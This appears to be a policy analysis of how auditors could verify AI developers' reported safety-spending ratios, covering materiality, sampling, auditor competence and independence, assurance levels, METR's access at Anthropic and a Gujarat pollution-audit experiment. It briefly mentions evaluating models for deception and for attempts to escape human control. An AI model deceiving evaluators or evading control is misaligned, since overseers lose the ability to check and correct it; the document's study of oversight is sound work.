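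Many sustainability figures are also easier to define. A company's carbon dioxide emissions can be measured without knowing why it burned the fuel, whereas the same computing job can be safety work or capability work depending on why the company ran it. The 73 percent also includes companies that obtained assurance on only a few of their figures, very possibly the easiest ones.

Still, the precedent is encouraging in one way, because accountants moved into an unfamiliar subject once reporting frameworks existed and companies wanted an auditor's signature. A legislature could commission a reporting framework for safety spending and have auditors apply ISAE 3000 without waiting years for a special auditing standard.

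### Materiality near the floor

Every conclusion about compliance "in all material respects" allows for small errors. An error is material if it could reasonably influence a decision by someone who relies on the report. For most purposes, a small error wouldn't do so. An investor who wants to know roughly what the example developer spends on safety, for instance, wouldn't care whether the figure was $1,000 million or $980 million.

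A regulator enforcing a 10 percent floor would care very much, because the first figure passes and the second fails. IAASB includes this among the factors auditors may need to weigh: whether an error affects compliance with a law, and whether a result deviates from a set threshold. Near the floor, then, an auditor should judge errors against the company's headroom:

headroom = reported safety spending − 10% of total spending

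Work mislabelled as safety stays in the total, so the company fails once the mislabelled amount exceeds its headroom. Omitting spending from the total is less serious, since each missing dollar raises required safety spending by only ten cents.

| Reported safety spending (million dollars) | Reported ratio | Company fails if mislabelled work exceeds | Company fails if spending missing from the total exceeds |
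|---|---|---|---|
| 1,006 | 10.06% | 6 | 60 |
| 1,050 | 10.5% | 50 | 500 |
| 1,200 | 12% | 200 | 2,000 |

The first row shows the figure the developer reached earlier by adding a little overhead and a little RLHF to its safety spending. To confirm that it passes, an auditor would have to determine the safety total to within 0.6 percent. Changing only the allocation base for overhead can move that total by more than ten times the headroom.

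An auditor in this position might be able to conclude that the reported ratio is fairly stated but not that the company has complied. ISAE 3000 allows for both kinds of conclusion, so the law should specify which one it requires. A regulator needs the conclusion on compliance. To make that possible, the law could require companies to exceed the floor by a margin that reflects the uncertainty in the figures. With a margin of $50 million, the example developer would have to report at least $1,050 million.

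The alternative is to treat a shortfall like unproven spending and add it to the next year's requirement. An error of $6 million would then no longer have important consequences, and the auditor could return to an ordinary materiality standard. This seems better than a margin, which moves the line to 10.5 percent and creates the same problem there.

Errors that are immaterial individually can also be material together. Ten mistakes of $5 million would use up $50 million of headroom, so the auditor has to plan for errors well below $50 million. A deliberate mislabelling of $2 million might be worth reporting even at a company with $200 million of headroom, because it raises doubts about everything else the same managers told the auditor.

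### What a sample can find

Suppose the example developer claims exactly $1,000 million of safety spending, but $200 million of it is really capability work, so the true ratio is 8 percent. The auditor draws 30 items at random, with each item's chance of selection weighted by its cost, much as Dean and Larsen would draw projects for publication.

Each draw has a 20 percent chance of landing on a false item. If the reviewers always recognise a false label when they see one, the chance that all 30 draws miss is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1 percent. That looks like an excellent audit. But recognising the label is the hard part, and reviewers will sometimes accept a false one. If they recognise a false label with probability r, then

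chance of finding nothing = (1 − 0.2 × r)³⁰

| Reviewers recognise a false label | Chance that 30 items reveal nothing | Items needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Average estimate of the mislabelled amount (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1% | 14 | 200 |
| Half the time | 4% | 29 | 100 |
| One time in ten | 55% | 149 | 20 |

On the first measure, the reviewers' skill and the sample size look interchangeable. The chance of finding nothing falls from 55 percent in the bottom row to about 30 percent if either the sample doubles to 60 items or the reviewers' success rate doubles to one in five.

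The last column shows why reviewers' skill matters more than sample size. Reviewers who recognise half of the false labels will, on average, find three in a sample of 30 instead of six, and estimate that $100 million is mislabelled when the true figure is $200 million. A sample of 3,000 would make them much more confident in the same wrong estimate. If the developer had $150 million of headroom, they would pass it when it should fail.

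The formula also overstates the assurance that large samples provide, because it assumes that each miss is independent. A company that has found a convincing way to describe coding research as reliability research will use it repeatedly, and reviewers who believe it once will probably believe it every time. If the team has an even chance of recognizing that the description is false, the chance of finding no misclassified items is about 50 percent, whether the team examines 30 items or 3,000.

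An audit budget should therefore go first to people who can tell what an experiment was for, and then to examining more experiments. ISAE 3000 lets auditors use outside experts, but the auditor remains solely responsible for the conclusion. Amended rules on using such experts take effect on 15 December 2026 (IAASB, 2026).

The regulator could measure the reviewers' skill instead of assuming it. Researchers could take 20 real capability projects, rewrite the descriptions to sound like safety work, and mix them in with genuine safety projects. If the reviewers caught ten of the 20, their estimated success rate would be about half, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 73 percent.

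The trial should also count false alarms. Reviewers who reject 5 percent of genuine safety projects would reject at least one in a sample of 30 about 79 percent of the time, even at an honest company. If reviewers reject one project, different reviewers should therefore check it again.

If the auditor finds that $200 million is mislabelled and the developer won't correct it, the auditor can no longer give a clean conclusion. In a qualified conclusion, the auditor states that the report is sound "except for" a named problem. In an adverse conclusion, the auditor states that the report as a whole is wrong, which seems right for an error that turns a pass into a fail. If the auditor can't tell whether the money is mislabelled because the developer withholds the files, the auditor may have to disclaim, meaning decline to give any conclusion.

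### What a clean opinion leaves out

A clean opinion on the ratio would mean that the developer had followed the spending rules closely enough, but not that the spending had made any model safer. A developer that spent the money on pointless reruns of old tests could receive the same opinion.

Accountants sometimes examine what spending achieved. ISAE 3000 treats "value for money" as a separate kind of engagement with its own criteria, and gives the example of a hospital emergency department. The criteria there might include the speed and quality of service, the number of patients treated per shift, and the cost compared with similar hospitals. A similar audit of safety research would need an accepted measure of how much safer a model had become.

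Many readers will take the auditor's opinion to mean more than it does. ICAEW notes that criteria designed for a regulator may not suit a wider audience, and ISAE 3000 requires a warning in the report when the criteria serve a special purpose. For a safety ratio, the warning should state that the auditor did not assess whether the models are safe. The auditor also has to read whatever else the developer publishes in the same document, and would have to object if the developer printed "independently audited for safety" next to its 10 percent ratio.

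## Who is fit to audit: competence, access and independence

An audit of a safety ratio depends on whether the people reading the project files can recognise a false label. A larger sample does little to help auditors who can't. Auditors also need access to the files and no reason to please the company. It is currently hard to find a team that meets all three conditions.

### The skills the job needs

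Confirming the example developer's $10,000 million total is ordinary cost accounting, which involves tracing invoices, checking how the company divides its overhead, and noticing if $500 million of staff costs has dropped out of an allocation base. Verifying the compute figures requires someone who knows how scheduling software records a job and what a chip's activity data should look like. Deciding whether a $50 million experiment was safety research requires people who have done machine-learning research.

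| | Cost accounting | Data-centre records | Judging AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firms | Strong | Moderate, since they already audit clients' computer systems | Weak without outside experts |
| AI evaluators | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| Government contract and tax auditors | Strong | Little experience with AI chips | Weak |
| Government AI institutes | Weak | Moderate | Strong |

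The Defense Contract Audit Agency, which checks the costs of US military contractors, probably knows more than anyone else about how companies charge overhead to the wrong contract. When assessing a cost depends on a technical question, its auditors ask government engineers for an opinion. A safety regulator could do the same if it had engineers to ask.

Few qualified auditors are available to hire. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the most advanced AI. They put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, at 15 to 20. Britain's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, and its American counterpart is much smaller. If five developers each needed ten such people all year, the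 audits would occupy 50 of them, and most already have other work.

### Borrowing an expert's judgement

Accounting standards let accountants rely on outside experts, which would help because few people have every skill needed to audit a safety ratio. An accountant who values a mine can rely on a geologist, and one who audits a safety ratio could rely on a machine-learning researcher. The international rules require the accountant to first judge whether the expert is competent, capable and objective. The two then agree on the scope of the work, and the accountant must understand the field well enough to evaluate the result.

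That last duty is hard to carry out here. An accountant can check a geologist's report against drilling records and the price of copper, but if a researcher reports that a project on "reliable software" is really about safety, the accountant has little to check that against except another researcher's opinion. A sensible firm would therefore ask two experts to classify the largest projects separately and look into every disagreement.

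The requirement to be objective may exclude many of the best candidates. New ethics rules, which cover periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, forbid accountants to use the work of an outside expert who lacks competence, capability or objectivity. A researcher who left the example developer last year and still holds its shares would have trouble meeting the objectivity requirement. Brundage and colleagues point out that former employees of private companies often can't sell their shares quickly.

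The evaluators could also lead, with accountants working for them. Brundage and colleagues would let large professional firms and specialist AI organisations combine either way, as long as one lead auditor is responsible for the whole audit. They worry that such teams dilute accountability. For a safety ratio, requiring two signatures might work better. An accounting firm would be responsible for the total and the allocation of shared costs, and a panel of researchers would be responsible for the classification. If the ratio turned out to be wrong, the regulator would know whose work to examine.

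### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires

A standard for AI auditors already exists, but it was written for certifying management systems, not for auditing safety spending. ISO/IEC 42006, issued in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that companies hire to certify their AI management systems. Such a system, described in ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews by which an organisation controls its use of AI.

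ISO/IEC 42006 adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers. A certification body has to define what its auditors must know about AI technology, its risks and the management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. It must also show that the auditors it assigns know this, and allow enough time for the audit. The independence rules are in the general standard, which bars a body from certifying a management system it helped the client design. The body normally has to wait two years after giving such help.

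A safety law could copy the requirement to document the competence each role needs and prove that each team has it, but it shouldn't accept the certificate as evidence of spending. A certifier can correctly find that a company has a good process for approving safety projects even if the company uses that process to report $200 million of coding research as safety spending. An auditor who understands AI risk management also may not know enough about research to recognize when a well-written project description is misleading.

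### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed proposal for filling this gap. Its lead organisation is the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank that former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026. The paper recommends that auditors check companies' claims about safety and security, and that they assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. It grades audits by how much they rely on trusting the company.

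| Level | Length | Evidence on compute | Rough cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Mostly the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Compute allocation records and samples of training logs | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed logs that are cryptographically hard to fake | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
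| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the upper two levels were based on the assumption that heavy investment would begin soon after January 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

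AAL-2 would catch carelessness, and gaps between a company's stated policy and its practice in the areas the auditors examine. But auditors at that level assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. A floor gives a company just below it a reason to deceive them, so a regulator would want AAL-3, which should catch most concealment.

Much of what AAL-3 adds, though, is aimed at concealment rather than relabelling. The paper's example of a conclusion at that level is that compute accounting has revealed no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. A run relabelled as safety work is still in the log, so this check would not expose the relabelling. For a safety ratio, the valuable parts of AAL-3 are the authority to interview anyone relevant and to read internal messages about safety. A legislature could grant those powers without waiting for the cryptography.

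Cost shouldn't be much of an obstacle. A $5 million annual audit would use 0.05 percent of the example developer's spending, and it might settle whether $200 million is in the right category.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of auditing is ahead of the science. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, she writes, and no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. This is a serious objection to an audit meant to establish whether a model is safe. It has less force against an audit of spending, because a law can define a ratio precisely enough that a company's claim to meet it is either true or false. The drafters of that law would still lack settled science at an earlier stage, when they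 decide which research counts.

### The White House accord

In the United States, companies are about to hire outside auditors before any of these questions is settled. Six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House accord in September 2026, which contained four commitments and no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force in early December.

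| What each company agreed to do | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Appoint an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical controls on safety | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check whether it is complying | January 2027 |

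None of the five is about spending. The pledges are voluntary, and as Stan notes, they set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The accord also doesn't specify the auditors' profession. By Anthropic's account, the signatories promised to work with independent "auditors or evaluators", which would cover an accounting firm or a laboratory that tests models for biological risks.

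Six companies looking for auditors in the same month will strain a very small market. Brundage and colleagues warned that demand that exceeds the supply of good auditors encourages corner-cutting. The January deadline may be more useful for a later spending law. Although the five commitments don't require it, a company that is already writing internal control standards could also record the purpose of each large computing job, which takes little effort at the start but is hard to reconstruct afterwards.

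### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is improving its models gives some idea of what good access looks like. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. That is roughly 1,100 hours on one question. If the example developer's safety spending were spread over 100 projects, the same effort would allow about 11 hours for each.

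*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes measurements from different stages of training, the amount of training compute in each domain, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. The assessors also saw staffing data but didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They had much of the data needed to calculate a safety ratio, but used it to answer a different question. The restricted access to internal systems would matter in a ratio audit, because an auditor who receives data chosen by the company can't be sure that the log is complete.

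Access let METR notice things that readers of Anthropic's public documents could not. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same risk report, in which the central estimate was just under two and the company said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. An auditor would face a similar gap if a company reported spending 10 percent on safety but privately believed the figure was 9.9, except that a legal duty would depend on the difference.

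#### What readers could check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the best evidence. But METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and to state whether its findings depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Readers can still test part of the argument. The main public estimate is that a composite of test scores has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. The estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. Readers can dispute those choices, but they have to take the scores of unreleased models on trust. They can't examine METR's analysis of what might slow progress down, because Anthropic redacted it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) relies on the public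 report, and even Cotra had not seen the unredacted one.

A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic for the full text. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

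The trade-off is real but much harsher than it needs to be. Although concern about rivals is a good reason not to publish a compute log, it is a poor reason to withhold the log from a regulator with a duty of confidentiality. A safety law should entitle the regulator to the auditor's whole file, so that the public is trusting an auditor whose work the regulator can check.

#### Terms that changed within a few weeks

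The conditions of METR's work at Anthropic varied a good deal over a short period. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the August risk report, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They worked only from the internal risk report.

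By then Anthropic had announced a broader arrangement. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says it has begun to give a METR team access like an employee's, and that it is also working with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), says the team has six people, with company hardware and desks, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

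Anthropic made these improvements by choice. Another developer could offer the October terms, including the veto, or offer nothing. Under a spending floor, the rules on access, redaction and publication would have to be the same for every company. Otherwise, readers would be comparing one developer's audited 10 percent with another's much less reliable 12 percent.

Deep access also makes the auditor a target. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, and it increased its spending on security. An auditor that held the compute logs of five developers would attract much more skilled attackers.

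### An experiment in Gujarat

Usually the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor. The best evidence on what happens when it doesn't comes from a two-year experiment with factories in western India. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

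The state of Gujarat required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions and sent the results to the regulator. Duflo and her colleagues took 473 of these plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and divided them at random. About half carried on as before. For the other half they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
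- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers went back to a random selection of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in smoke, when the true figure was 59 percent. Their readings clustered just under the limit. Under the new arrangements, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a plant. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and those that had polluted most made the largest cuts.

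Some auditing firms worked in both groups at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied. These firms knew how to measure smoke, so lack of skill can't explain the false readings they reported when the plant was paying them.

#### How far it carries over

The part about incentives probably applies to AI developers too. A developer just below its spending floor has as much reason as a factory to prefer a lenient auditor, and the cluster of readings under the limit resembles the Chinese firms' cluster at the tax threshold.

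The re-measurement used in Gujarat would work poorly for audits of AI safety spending. A second engineer with a working instrument can show that the first reading was false, but if a second group of researchers disagrees with the auditor about whether a project was safety work, either could be wrong. Paying auditors to agree with the second group might only teach them to guess its opinions. A regulator could get closer to the Gujarat design by basing part of the auditor's fee on how many planted capability projects the auditor catches.

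The experiment also changed four things together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve alone. It covered hundreds of plants, whereas with only five AI developers and perhaps four competent audit teams, a company would soon know every auditor it might be assigned and could build friendly relations with all of them. Factories cleaned up because the regulator could punish a bad reading, so honest audits would have had less effect under a voluntary scheme like the accord.

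Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment for its own audit scheme in 2015. For AI audits, Brundage and colleagues suggest several sources of money other than the audited company, including insurers, an industry levy and a pool run by the regulator. They recommend none yet because the evidence is thin, but they would forbid payment by the company at AAL-3 and above. A pool covering five developers at $5 million each would need only $25 million a year.

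### Few experts and shared money

Financial auditors often have to monitor how much of their income comes from one client, and the usual threshold for concern is 10 or 15 percent of fees. A specialist firm that audited only five AI developers of equal size would get 20 percent of its fees from each. To get below 15 percent it would need seven such clients, and there may not be that many. Applying this rule to AI safety audits would therefore favour big accounting firms, which know less about the research but would pass easily because one AI client hardly affects their income.

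Non-profit evaluators can decline fees from the companies they assess, but they still depend on those companies. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. It also needs Anthropic's permission for any future assessment. Brundage and colleagues say this dependence implicitly pressures evaluators to avoid findings that could lose them access.

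Donations can also create some conflict of interest. The Decoder reports that AVERI raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies. Brundage says these donors know what goes on inside the companies and want more accountability, which is plausible, but they may also own shares whose value depends on how an audit turns out. AVERI is a think tank and doesn't need to pass the independence test for an auditor, but an organisation that signed off ratios would at least have to disclose such donors.

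People also move between the two sides, as Brundage did, because most of the relevant experience is at the companies. The proposals for auditing come from the same small field. *Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors from METR, Apollo Research and other groups that could expect work from an audit requirement, and METR and AVERI both helped found the forum that wrote the first standard for evaluators. That's no reason to dismiss the proposals, but a legislature should ask somebody outside the field to review the rules on independence.

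#### What the evaluators reply

METR can cite its record as evidence of independence. METR (2026) wrote in May that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the underlying survey. Three months later Anthropic gave METR more access than before. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. METR says that participants in its earlier report on four companies could approve which private evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control.

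This is good evidence that criticism needn't end an evaluator's relationship with a developer. But most of it concerns one company, which had publicly committed to outside assessment, and no fine depended on the findings. An evaluator whose report would force a developer to move $200 million might be less welcome.

Brundage and colleagues argue that strictly excluding people with ties to the company would leave too few auditors. They would bar a lead auditor from holding shares in the company, but let recent employees work on narrow technical questions under someone else's supervision, with their interests disclosed. For a safety ratio, that seems reasonable if the narrow question is how a training script works. But a shareholder shouldn't decide whether a project counts as safety, because that is the central judgement of the audit.

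### Comparing the remedies

Licensing deals with competence. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates with specialities, and they would train academic researchers, who have many of the skills and could use the income. A licence for classifying safety research should include a practical test on real projects, because knowing the rules is easier than applying them. Licensing does not stop a competent auditor from reporting dishonestly to keep a client, as qualified auditors in Gujarat did.

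Rotation keeps auditors from becoming too familiar with the company they audit. In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit must step down after five years, and the European Union generally makes such companies change audit firms after ten. AI developers change so fast that either period would be too long, but replacing the whole team every year or two would lose knowledge that took months to acquire. AAL-3 relies on engagements of several years for that reason. Replacing the lead auditor every two or three years and keeping the rest of the team looks like a fair compromise.

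Assigning auditors and paying them from a common pool is the option with the best evidence, and it directly reduces their incentive to please the companies they audit. The regulator would need to check whether each auditor holds shares in the company or has recently worked there. It would also gain influence over the auditors, which a government could use to favour or punish a particular company. Brundage and colleagues would guard against political capture of an oversight body by giving it several sources of funding and letting more than one government appoint its board.

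Public inspection means that an official body re-examines the auditors' work. In the United States, the PCAOB inspects the largest accounting firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinion in 46 percent of the audits it examined in 2023 and 39 percent of those it examined in 2024. It picks many of those audits because they look risky, so the typical audit is better. Even so, these failures occurred in firms with a century of practice and settled rules, which suggests that nobody should rely on the first opinions on safety ratios without checking them.

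A legislature that could adopt only two of these should probably choose assignment from a common pool and public inspection. Inspectors would see the evidence that companies keep from the public, and with about five audits a year, they could review every one. The inspectorate would compete with the auditors for the same few hundred people, so it would have to pay more than a government salary, as the PCAOB does.
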